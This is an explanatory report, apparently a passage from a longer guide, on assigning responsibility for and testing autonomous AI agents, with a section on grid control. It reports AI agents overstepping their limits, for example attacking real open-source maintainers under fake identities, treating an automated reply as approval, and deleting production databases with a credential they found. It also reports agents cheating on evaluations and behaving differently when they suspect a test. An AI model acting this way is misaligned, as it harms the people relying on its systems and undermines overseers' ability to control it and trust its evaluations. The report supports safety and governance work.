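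The agent itself also has to stay the same. A new permission makes possible failures that the old trial could not have revealed. For example, 30,000 clean runs by an agent without email access provide no evidence on whether it would email a confidential contract to the wrong person. A new tool brings in text that the agent has never handled, which may include hidden instructions. A new model version can change how the agent responds to everything. Earlier results still have some value as evidence, but there is no formula for how much to discount them, so the cautious course is to move the agent back a stage and restart the count for every action the change could affect. Restarts may be frequent. If a vendor updated its model monthly, an agent carrying out 1,000 actions a day would reach its 30,000th clean run just as the next version arrived.

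### Out-of-scope actions in the July tests

Much of the best public evidence on out-of-scope actions comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* covers a July 2026 evaluation in which agents had to find protected data inside a simulated computer network. In ten of the 122 runs, which covered seven models, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

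Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run out of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. By the 3/*n* rule, 44 clean runs by a single model would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 7%, and the upper limit for each of these five is higher because the 44 runs were split among them.

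In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

AISI ran the tests under unusual conditions, giving the agents internet access so that they could download tools and switching off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not complete the task within the permitted scope. This mistake only partly explains why agents went out of scope,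 because they also did so in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

The runs were not independent either, so the percentages are rough. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. One agent also left public messages for others working on the same task, and later agents found those messages and reused accounts it had left behind. An operator running its own trial can avoid this problem by resetting the environment after each run and preventing agents from leaving anything for later runs.

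### The September tests of GPT-6 Astra

AISI next tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI called the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. AISI again switched off the cyber filters, but this time it simulated the internet. Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never managed it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally completed such attacks when AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope.

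Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply with the instruction to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. The 29.2% figure therefore applies to an agent whose more obvious options have already failed, and an agent starting afresh might go out of scope less often.

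In OpenAI's own tests, the same two models ranked in the opposite order. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to the security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI also reported that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. All these results could be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. But if a buyer had seen only one set of results, their choice of model would have depended on which set it was.

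### What an operator can take from these tests

The 29% and 3% rates do not predict how often an office agent would go out of scope in ordinary use. A purchasing agent, for example, would not be asked to break into a network, and its vendor's filters would normally be on. AISI cautioned that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions, could not say how likely the behaviour was elsewhere, and had no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

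The behaviour arose partly because agents kept looking for a way to finish a task that seemed impossible. Such tasks are common in offices. For example, a supplier discontinues a part, or a form requires a number that the applicant does not have. An operator's trial should include plenty of tasks that the agent cannot properly complete, and count a run on these tasks as clean only if the agent stops and reports the problem. Trials with only solvable tasks would miss this kind of failure.

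Astra's handling of the automated reply also suggests that an agent waiting for permission should not be able to treat an out-of-office message as approval. Software outside the model can enforce this by allowing the action only after a named person has given valid approval.

AISI was also slow to notice the activity that began on 25 July. General security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff then ended every run within an hour. AISI has since begun introducing monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen, and now requires a specific reason for giving agents internet access. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) said that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. The same principle should apply to live systems, where people have more to lose.

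AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier models, and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. Anthropic later measured how much the choice of model mattered by restarting the attempted attack from one point in the record. Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. If an operator had replaced one of those models with Mythos 5, the old model's record would not have been a reliable guide to the new one's behaviour.

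In July 2026 AISI also published a study of cheating in its cyber evaluations, where each task has a defined scope and rules. Cheating rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder, and AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating. It attributed much of the difference to how developers had trained each model. Operators can rarely inspect that training, so they have to test each new version. Published results also go out of date quickly, and AISI has already tested a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on other cyber tasks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

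### Agents that behave differently under test

The agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. This weakens trial evidence more than a small sample does, because running more trials does not fix it. Clean runs put an upper bound on the failure rate only under trial conditions. If the agent behaves differently in live use, 30,000 clean runs in the sandbox may reveal no more about the failure rate there than 30 would.

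This can happen even if the agent isn't scheming. Developers select and train models partly on how well they do in tests, so a model may learn to be more careful when a task looks like a test. A sandbox full of suppliers with names like "Test Company 1" looks very much like a test, and more realistic names may not be enough to disguise it. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators, despite measures to prevent this.

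Conversely, an agent may take more risks because it treats the people it might harm as fictional. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this possibility by recreating the July evaluation in simulations. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 often stated that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid grounds for believing so. Adding statements that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

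The model correctly concluded that these experiments were simulations, though its reasons were bad. The experiments can't establish exactly what it would do to someone it was certain was real, but they do make "it thought it was only a test" a weak excuse for a failed trial. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count undesired behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, and operators should do the same.

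Measuring a model's awareness of testing is difficult. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for developers, found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of being evaluated in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the news site Forkast. The newer model may notice tests less often, or it may notice them just as often but write about it less. AISI and Anthropic similarly disagree over whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they were aware of the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A benefits agency or water company is unlikely to settle a question on which a government testing institute and the model's developer disagree.

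The restricted stage partly avoids the problem. The purchasing agent drafts real orders for real suppliers, so it has no artificial setting to recognise, and a buyer still catches its mistakes. The operator can compare the agent's failure rate on these orders with its rate in the sandbox, and a large gap would show that the sandbox results were misleading. After the agent begins sending orders itself, staff can keep checking a random sample without alerting it. An agent could still behave differently once it had more power, so the spending limit and supplier restrictions should remain even after a long clean record.

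### Analysing the whole system

Some accidents happen even when every component works as designed. To find out how, the agencies recommend a safety analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and refer readers to material on it from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. For every command, they ask how it could cause harm if it were missing, unnecessary, badly timed or of the wrong duration. Finally, they look for reasons why a controller might issue or omit a command in one of these harmful ways.

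Suppose the water utility adds a second agent to monitor its stock. Each morning this agent counts the pressure sensors in the warehouse and, if there are fewer than five, asks the purchasing agent to order ten. Delivery takes ten days. The stock agent finds three sensors on the first morning and requests ten more, then does the same every morning until the first delivery arrives. By then the utility has ordered 100 sensors, although every count was accurate and every order matched the request.

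An STPA diagram would show that the stock agent receives no information about outstanding orders. The harmful command is a request for sensors while an earlier order is outstanding, and the remedy is to include outstanding orders in the stock count. Neither testing each agent separately nor using a sandbox where simulated suppliers delivered immediately would have revealed the problem.

The agencies also recommend STPA-Sec, a version of the method that covers security, and CAST, a related method for investigating incidents. STPA does not produce a failure rate, so an operator cannot use it to show that an agent is reliable enough for more autonomy. It can identify situations the trial should include, such as slow deliveries. The operator should repeat the analysis whenever a new tool or permission changes the diagram.

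## Two production systems deleted by agents, and who answered for it

In December 2025 and April 2026, coding agents reportedly deleted live systems while trying to fix something else. The companies involved disagreed in public about whose fault it was. Their disagreement shows what an operator needs to settle before giving an agent access to a system that people depend on.

### PocketOS, April 2026

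PocketOS, a small American company, makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account of the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. PocketOS was using Cursor, Anysphere's coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as its model. The company kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company.

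The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them, when it found a login credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume on Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. This required an API token, a string of characters that lets software give commands to another service, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he did not know it could also delete data. The agent sent one command, which deleted the company's production database within nine seconds.

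Railway carried out the command immediately, although a person who deleted the same volume through its website would have had 48 hours to undo it. The backups Crane could see disappeared too, and the latest copy he could restore was three months old. The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

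Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) describes an outage of more than 30 hours, which matches the time that had passed when Crane wrote his post. At that point, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway eventually recovered it, and Crane announced this on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Railway had kept separate offsite backups for disasters such as a fire at a data centre.

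The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane's post describes a Friday afternoon and calls 23 April the day before the incident. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page give the same date. IT Brew places the deletion in May, and ITPro, writing on 5 May, has it "earlier this month", but a copy of Crane's post was online by 26 April. The Five Eyes agencies published their guidance a week after the deletion.

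Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway, and thought Railway's failures were arguably worse because they affected all its customers. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, replied for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He wrote that Railway's API had always carried out any command with a valid token, and that automated scripts relied on this, but he conceded that the process for creating tokens did not make it obvious which kind to choose. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. Anthropic had not responded when Live Science published its article, which does not quote Anysphere either.

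Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane says that every Railway token has full authority. Abdelwahab says that customers could already restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that this one covered the whole account. Both may be partly right, because the restrictions Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works but not what it can do there. A token for managing the production system's domains might therefore still have been able to delete the production database.

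### Amazon, December 2025

Much less is public about the second incident. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, published in February 2026, relies on four people familiar with the matter, who said engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had let its Kiro coding agent make certain changes in mid-December. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers use to examine their cloud costs was interrupted for 13 hours. Neither the newspaper nor Amazon has explained exactly what the task was, how quickly the damage occurred or how engineers restored the service.

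According to the newspaper's sources, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them and gave the tools the same permissions. Changes like this one normally needed a second person's approval, but the engineers had not required it. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

In its public reply, Amazon blamed user error, "not AI". It does not deny that Kiro was involved, but told the newspaper that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. Amazon said the interruption was brief and affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had enquired about it. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

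It is less clear whether there was a second outage. Employees told the Financial Times about an earlier one involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon addressed "both instances" in its comment to the newspaper and said the earlier one had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It then published a statement calling the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the earlier disruption was purely internal, but Amazon has not said that it was. The newspaper repeated its claim of at least two incidents in a later report, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*.

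### Why it is hard to establish the cause

The Five Eyes guidance covers this difficulty under accountability risks. In its example, several agents work together to approve payments or update records, each handling part of the task. If a payment is wrong, investigators may be unable to tell which agent or design choice caused the error. Agents can also start further tasks or create sub-agents without their operator noticing.

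PocketOS apparently had only one agent at work, but four companies were involved in the deletion. PocketOS set the task, Anthropic's model chose the deletion, Anysphere's software sent the command and Railway's servers carried it out. To Railway, the command looked like any other request with a valid token. Railway could presumably identify the token from its records, but not tell that an agent had taken it from an unrelated file.

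When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it answered that it had guessed only the staging environment would be affected, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane presents this as a confession, but The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* rejects that reading. Live Science explains that a language model generates such an answer from patterns in its training and from the conversation so far. By then the conversation covered the deleted database and showed the user's anger, so the model could have produced a convincing apology whatever had caused the deletion. The apology is therefore not evidence that the agent's explanation is correct, though it may be.

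Repeating the task once would not settle the matter either. The Five Eyes guidance warns that randomness in the model or a change in its surroundings can produce a different action. If PocketOS ran the same job again and the agent stopped to ask for help, the fault in the first run might still be a common one. Replaying the session many times, as Anthropic did after AISI's July tests, would reveal more. But that requires a full record of the session and the same version of the model, and a small customer may have neither.

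### What the agencies recommend

The agencies advise organisations to define legal accountability and "risk ownership" for agents in their policies, and to assign responsibility for errors clearly. They do not say that the owner must be a named person. Naming one is still sensible, because people need someone to call at any hour, and members of a department can each assume that a colleague is dealing with the problem. The owner also needs the power to refuse or withdraw the agent, or she will be blamed for failures she had no power to prevent.

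An operator's policy determines who inside the organisation answers for an agent. It can't bind a vendor or change what the law requires, so the operator also needs vendor contracts that match the policy.

The Five Eyes guidance recommends unified audit logs that cover every exchange between agents, along with records of which tools an agent used, what information it retrieved and who delegated which powers to it. A single timeline of the PocketOS records would show the credential error, the agent's search for a token, the file where it found one and the command it sent to Railway. An investigator could see within minutes that the agent had used a token intended for another purpose, but not why it had gone looking for one.

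The agencies recommend answering that question with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings for the causes of its output. But an operator that rents a model through a vendor will rarely have the access these tools require. Unified logs are more achievable, but they also depend on other companies because, as the agencies note, tools may operate outside an agent's monitoring boundary. Even if PocketOS had logged everything on its own computers, it would still have needed Railway to establish what had happened to the backups.

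### Whether "user error" is a fair description

Amazon argues that the same misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool, or without one. This is reasonable, since Kiro could not have deleted the environment if the engineer had held narrower permissions. But the environment would also have survived if Kiro had chosen a different repair, so "user error" describes only part of the cause.

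The same permission can also be much more dangerous when an agent holds it. Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers with excessive access make a destructive mistake once in 10,000 sessions, and agents with the same access make one once in 1,000. At 5,000 sessions a year for each group, the engineers would cause one incident every two years and the agents would cause five a year. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it has not published the rates that would show this.

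Amazon's remedy also suggests that the fault went beyond one engineer's settings, since mandatory peer review changes how the whole organisation works. The newspaper's sources added that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. An employer that promotes agents and lets them inherit its engineers' permissions shares responsibility for the result. Amazon also sells Kiro to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't blame the product.

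It is unclear whether anyone at PocketOS granted the agent access. When critics said the company had given it too much, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. Crane had created the token, and keeping it in a file the agent could read was careless. But that is a different error from giving the agent the token, and neither amounts to approving a deletion.

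### The cases against the operator, the vendor and the developer

PocketOS, the operator, was the only company that knew how much its customers depended on the database. It let an agent work where the agent could read a live credential stored in plain text. It also had no recent backup outside Railway, although Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The Daily WTF compares an agent to a table saw, which is safe only if the person using it takes responsibility for safety. The comparison fits the storage of keys better than the deletion, because a table saw can't look for another way to keep running after someone cuts its power.

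Anysphere, the vendor, had advertised protection against this kind of accident. According to Crane, its documentation describes "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from damaging production systems, and PocketOS had added safety rules of its own. Crane also writes that in December 2025, before the deletion, an Anysphere employee acknowledged a critical bug in a mode that was supposed to restrict what the agent could do. Customers can't inspect such protections closely, so they have to rely on the vendor's description. In Anysphere's defence, that description doesn't promise that the guardrails will stop every destructive command.

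Anthropic developed the model that chose the action. The model went beyond its task, used a credential that nobody had given it for this purpose, and ran an irreversible command on a guess. Operators and vendors can restrict a model, but only its developer can retrain it, and a tendency to act this way would affect every product that uses the model. But Anthropic could not have known what the token unlocked, and one deletion doesn't show how often the model behaves this way.

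Railway didn't build, sell or run the agent, but it could probably have prevented the loss with the least effort. It already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, and it needed only days to extend that delay to its API, where it now protects customers whatever agent they use. Holding one company more responsible in this case doesn't make the others less so, because a better-stored token, a working guardrail, a more cautious model or a delayed deletion would each have been enough to save the database.

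The car rental firms had bought their software from PocketOS, so they turned to it on Saturday morning. Customers of a public utility are in the same position, except that they can't switch to another utility. The utility should therefore be fully accountable to them, and then recover what it can from its own suppliers.

### How Singapore divides responsibility

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework goes further than the Five Eyes guidance in dividing responsibility between organisations. One of its four parts advises organisations on making people "meaningfully accountable". IMDA updated the framework in May with advice on third-party agents and on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI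 Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

The organisation that deploys the agent has the central role. According to the law firm CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, it should define responsibilities in its internal policies and agree with outside parties, such as model developers, how to divide risk and obligations. The framework also advises linking agents to a supervising person or department that authorises what they do. The Five Eyes agencies also want responsibility assigned, but do not explain how to divide it with suppliers.

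Singapore also gives some responsibility to the people who use agents. Organisations should tell users what the agent can do, what data it can access and what they are responsible for, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. CMS adds that users should have enough information to hold the organisation accountable. Holding users responsible on this basis is fair to an employee trained to supervise an agent, but it would be unfair to a household whose water bill an agent got wrong, because being told about the agent gives the household no control over it.

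As CMS describes it, the framework leaves the split to negotiation. A large utility may be able to negotiate with a vendor, but a company the size of PocketOS will usually have to accept standard terms. Even a utility may have no direct contract with the model's developer, and will then need its vendor to pass the obligations on.

### Duties for one agent at a water utility

Suppose the water utility wants an agent to maintain its billing software. The agent will test updates in a staging environment and prepare them for release, and an engineer will install them. It has no access to pumps or valves. A mistake like the one at PocketOS could still delete the payment records of every household in the district. The utility could divide the duties like this:

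| Duty | Who has it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Approve its use | The chief information officer, after a security review | Sign a document that lists the agent's task and permissions; approve any new permission, tool or model version |
| Own the risk | The head of billing, by name, with a named deputy | Accept or refuse the remaining risk, pay for backups and answer for errors |
| Stop it | Any engineer on duty | Cut off the agent's credentials at once, without asking anyone; only the head of billing can allow a restart |
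| Report failures | Whoever notices first, then the head of billing | Tell the head of billing within an hour; she informs the chief executive, affected customers and any regulator that requires it |
| Investigate | A team outside billing | Save the logs, establish the sequence of events and recommend changes |

The head of billing owns the risk because her department suffers if the records disappear and benefits if the updates arrive sooner. The engineer who configures the agent would be a poor choice because he could not refuse a project his managers wanted. A different person approves the agent's use so that someone with no stake in faster updates examines the request.

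Stopping the agent has to be easier than restarting it, because an engineer who stops it unnecessarily delays an update by a few hours, but one who waits for permission may lose the database. Revoking the agent's credentials must also cut off any sub-agents, and the utility should practise doing this. In the PocketOS case, nobody could have reacted within nine seconds, so the utility also needs its hosting company to delay deletions.

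Staff should also report near misses, such as an agent that searches for a token and fails to find one. They are less likely to do so if managers call every incident "user error". The utility could promise not to discipline staff for honest mistakes they report promptly.

The contract with the agent's vendor has to make these duties possible. The utility needs complete session records, including the model version, that it can export and combine with its own logs. It also needs notice before the model changes and prompt warning when the same agent causes damage at another customer. If the vendor advertises a guardrail against destructive commands, the contract should describe what the guardrail blocks and let the utility test it.

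The contract must also settle who pays for the damage. Suppose the subscription costs $60,000 a year, the vendor's liability is limited to one year's fees, and rebuilding the billing records costs $900,000. The utility would recover at most $60,000 and bear at least $840,000 itself. It could negotiate a higher limit or buy insurance, but the head of billing should know how much the utility could lose before she accepts the risk.

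The utility needs a separate agreement with the company that hosts its data. The agreement should require the company to delay deletions however the command is sent, keep backups that cannot be accessed with the agent's credentials, and restore them within a set time. Crane, who waited more than 30 hours to learn whether his data still existed, wants hosting companies to publish these recovery times. The utility should also restore a backup every few months to check that it works.

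## Agents in power grids and other physical control systems

Railway could restore PocketOS's data because it had kept another copy, but a power company can't restore a burnt-out transformer from a copy. In operational technology (OT), an agent's error acts on physical equipment, and the damage can spread without a second mistake. Suppose two power lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts (MW), share a town's demand of 150 MW equally. If an agent opens the breaker on one line, all 150 MW moves to the other. Protective equipment disconnects the overloaded line before the heat damages it, and the town loses power.

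Restarting equipment can be dangerous too. A gas boiler that relights before its fans have cleared the unburnt fuel can explode. A grid that reconnects a whole city at once may collapse again, because all the heaters and fridge motors start drawing power at the same time. An emergency stop for an agent in operational technology (OT) therefore has to leave something else in control of the equipment.

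Some OT also has to respond faster than a language model can. When a tree falls on a transmission line, a relay has to detect the fault and open a breaker within about a tenth of a second. An LLM usually takes seconds to answer, so it could only do slower work, such as planning maintenance. Pumps and relays can also stay in service for decades, while a vendor may replace an agent's model within a year. Each replacement weakens the evidence from earlier trials.

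### The principles for AI in operational technology

The main official advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries published on 3 December 2025. The nine are the six agencies behind the Five Eyes guidance, the FBI, and the German and Dutch cyber security agencies. The document sets out four principles, which are not legally binding, and covers machine learning, LLMs and AI agents.

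The first principle is to understand AI. The agencies warn that LLMs can invent plausible but false information, and conclude that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. "Safety" here means physical safety, so this doesn't rule out using an LLM to draft a maintenance schedule. But the boundary is hard to draw, because postponing the repair of a pressure relief valve is both a scheduling decision and a safety decision. Staff who rely on AI can also lose the skill to run equipment by hand. The agencies want staff to practise checking AI output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses.

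Under the second principle, organisations consider whether they should use AI in their OT at all, and whether an established technology would do the job. If they go ahead, CISA and its partners prefer designs that push data out of the control network and give the AI system no permanent way back in. A water utility could copy its pressure readings to an office server every minute and let an agent read them there. An attacker who took over the agent could see the readings but could not open a valve. The agent could not open one either, so any agent that operates equipment needs a connection that the agencies would rather avoid.

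This principle also covers vendors, some of whom now sell OT devices with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. The agencies advise buyers to require details of these features in the contract, ask whether the device can work without continuous internet access, and keep the ability to switch the AI off.

The third principle covers governance and testing. Testing should begin on purpose-built equipment and move to realistic systems that include physical hardware before the AI enters a live system, where testing should continue. The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit IT, and that AI may not meet the safety certifications OT requires. Operators should also set performance thresholds below which a process returns to running without AI.

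The fourth principle covers oversight and failure. "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," the agencies write, so an operator can't pass that responsibility to a vendor's software. They advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before staff notice them. Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Manual fallback works only if enough trained people are on shift, so an operator should account for that need before counting staff cuts as savings from an agent.

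### Outage requests at the California grid operator

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs most of the state's high-voltage grid and coordinates reliability across much of the western United States. Power companies ask it for permission to take lines and generators out of service, usually for maintenance. Staff check each request because outages that are safe on their own can be dangerous together, as when a company wants to repair one of two parallel lines while the other is already off.

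CAISO uses an LLM system called Genie to help with these checks. The software company Open Access Technology International (OATI) built it. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes how staff tested four components separately in July 2025. One component picks out important terms in a request's free-text notes. Another finds similar past outages, and others compile nightly reports. OATI runs the models in its own data centres, which already held CAISO's data.

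CAISO's *CEO Report* (2025) still called the project a pilot at the end of that year. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that it was live in production by the time of a 2026 engineering conference in Montreal. Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, so he has a product to sell, but he was summarising a talk by Gopakumar Gopinathan of CAISO. The region has more than 500 new generation requests and 200 new transmission requests a day, and reviewing a day's outages takes analysts about 40 hours. Genie analyses more than 500 requests in under eight minutes each night, before the reviewers start work. Khuhro does not report how many of the 40 hours this saves or how many problems Genie misses.

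Some parts of Genie are more like agents than others. OATI calls its components agents, but the one that answers questions about operating procedures is closer to a chatbot with a search tool, and the nightly report resembles an ordinary scheduled program that uses an LLM. Another component monitors critical outages and raises alerts as conditions change, and a central program coordinates them all. Together they choose and carry out some steps towards a goal, so Genie probably meets a broad definition of an AI agent. But it only searches, calculates and writes. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan wrote during the pilot, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, that Genie's suggestions would remain advisory and that staff would keep the final decision. Khuhro reports that reviewers still make the final decision. None of these accounts describes Genie approving an outage or operating a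 breaker.

### From reading reports to operating breakers

An agent could do more than read requests. It could recommend a switching plan, which is a sequence of breakers to open and close, or it could carry the plan out. These three tasks use much of the same information, but an error costs far more at each step:

| Task | What an error could do | Can someone undo it? | Controls it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
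| Read outage reports and flag problems | Hide a conflict from the reviewers | Yes, if a reviewer notices before the work starts | A read-only copy of the data; a source for each finding; human checks on a sample of unflagged requests |
| Recommend a switching plan | Persuade staff to overload a line | Yes, until somebody carries out the plan | The controls above; a simulation of every step; a qualified person with enough time to reject the plan |
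| Execute the plan | Cause a blackout, or electrify a line that a crew is repairing | Often not | The controls above; approval of each step; separate software that limits which breakers the agent can use; safety interlocks it can't change; staff ready to take over |

Only the reading task clearly fits the Five Eyes agencies' low-risk rule. Sampling unflagged requests matters even for that task, because reviewers who check only what the agent flags won't see what it misses.

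In dangerous weather, utilities sometimes cut power deliberately to keep their lines from starting wildfires. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes a model that recommends further lines to disconnect during these *public safety power shutoffs*. The researchers trained it to imitate the decisions of a conventional optimisation program. It writes its plans in a fixed format so that other software can check them, and it is meant to work with utilities' existing analysis tools rather than replace them.

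An LLM agent's plan has to be checked before any equipment moves. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, propose such a check for process plants that develop faults outside their programmed responses. The LLM suggests a way to bring the plant to a safe state, and a separate validator tests the suggestion against rules or in a simulation. The LLM therefore doesn't make the final decision, but the check is only as reliable as the validator's model of the plant. If a valve has stuck open and the simulation assumes that it closed, the validator can approve a dangerous plan.

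CAISO's *RC West Oversight Committee* (2026), a set of slides from August, lists instructions that its reliability staff issued over the summer. On 16 June, a wildfire threatened lines in Nevada, and staff feared that overloads would cascade. They ordered load shedding, which means cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid. Load shedding followed another set of wildfires on 1 August. An agent that executed decisions at this level would be choosing who loses electricity, and restoring power later would not undo the outage.

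### Tests on simulated grids

Most experiments with agents on grids use simulators. Engineers describe a grid by its buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. A power flow calculation then finds the voltage at each bus and the power on each line. Sometimes the calculation fails to converge, meaning it can't find a consistent answer, often because the grid as described could not hold its voltage. An engineer then has to work out what is wrong and try corrections.

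*RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on this task, using two simulated grids with 46 cases each. The models could adjust generator voltages, transformer settings and devices that support voltage, but they could not open lines or cut off customers. On the 89-bus grid, Claude Opus 5 solved 47.8% of cases as a chatbot that had to commit to a sequence of corrections without seeing their effects. It solved all of them as an agent that could test each correction in the simulator. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 82.6% to 100%, and three other models also reached 100% as agents.

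These results are impressive, but the researchers ran each case only once per set-up. By the 3/*n* rule, 46 successes out of 46 are consistent with a failure rate of about 6%. A case could also count as solved with some voltages still outside the normal range. Part of the success was due to one of the agent's tools, which tried up to 12 corrections in the simulator and ranked them, taking about half a minute per call. A conventional program that always chose the top-ranked correction might have solved some of the same cases.

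Adding more agents didn't reliably help. When three copies of a model divided the work, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 97.8% to 87.0%, and DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 63.0% to 15.2%. DeepSeek often failed to submit its correction in the required format, which has nothing to do with understanding electricity.

*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) reports that the success rate of an agent for repairing faulty grid cases fell from 61.5% on a 14-bus grid to 46.2% on 30 buses and 23.1% on 57. On the largest grid, 162 of 321 violations of operating limits remained. The average number of tool calls more than tripled from the smallest grid to the largest, and the agent ran out of allowed steps on larger grids. Agents in *RestoreBench* did far better on a larger grid, which suggests that size alone doesn't determine success. The two studies also used different tasks, tools and step limits.

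*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) tested an assistant for transmission control rooms on a digital twin, a software copy of a grid. The assistant attempted 118 tasks five times each and succeeded in 93.7% of the 590 runs on a conservative count. It did worst on tasks with several steps (86.7%), followed by time-series analysis (90.0%) and inputs designed to mislead it (91.4%). It never broke any of the rules that the system had to obey in every run. But if the five runs of each task always went the same way, they amount to only 118 independent cases, and the rate of violations could still be as high as about 2.5%.

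Some failures came from the software around the model. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (2026), an agent detected that it had omitted a value from a series of calculations and tried to rerun them with the value included. A cache, which stores earlier results to save time, matched the new request to the old one and returned the flawed results. *PowerDAG* (2026) addresses a related weakness, in which a tool fails silently because an earlier step is missing. Removing the software that supervises each step lowered the first-attempt success rate by up to 23%.

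Agents can also misjudge what matters. In *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (2026), agents managed a household's simulated devices before, during and after a power cut. One turned off the fridge to save power because it considered the fridge non-critical. Another treated a disaster alert as a software bug and tried to file a report about it. In another case, an agent applied a rule for outages after the power had returned.

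### A test on real equipment

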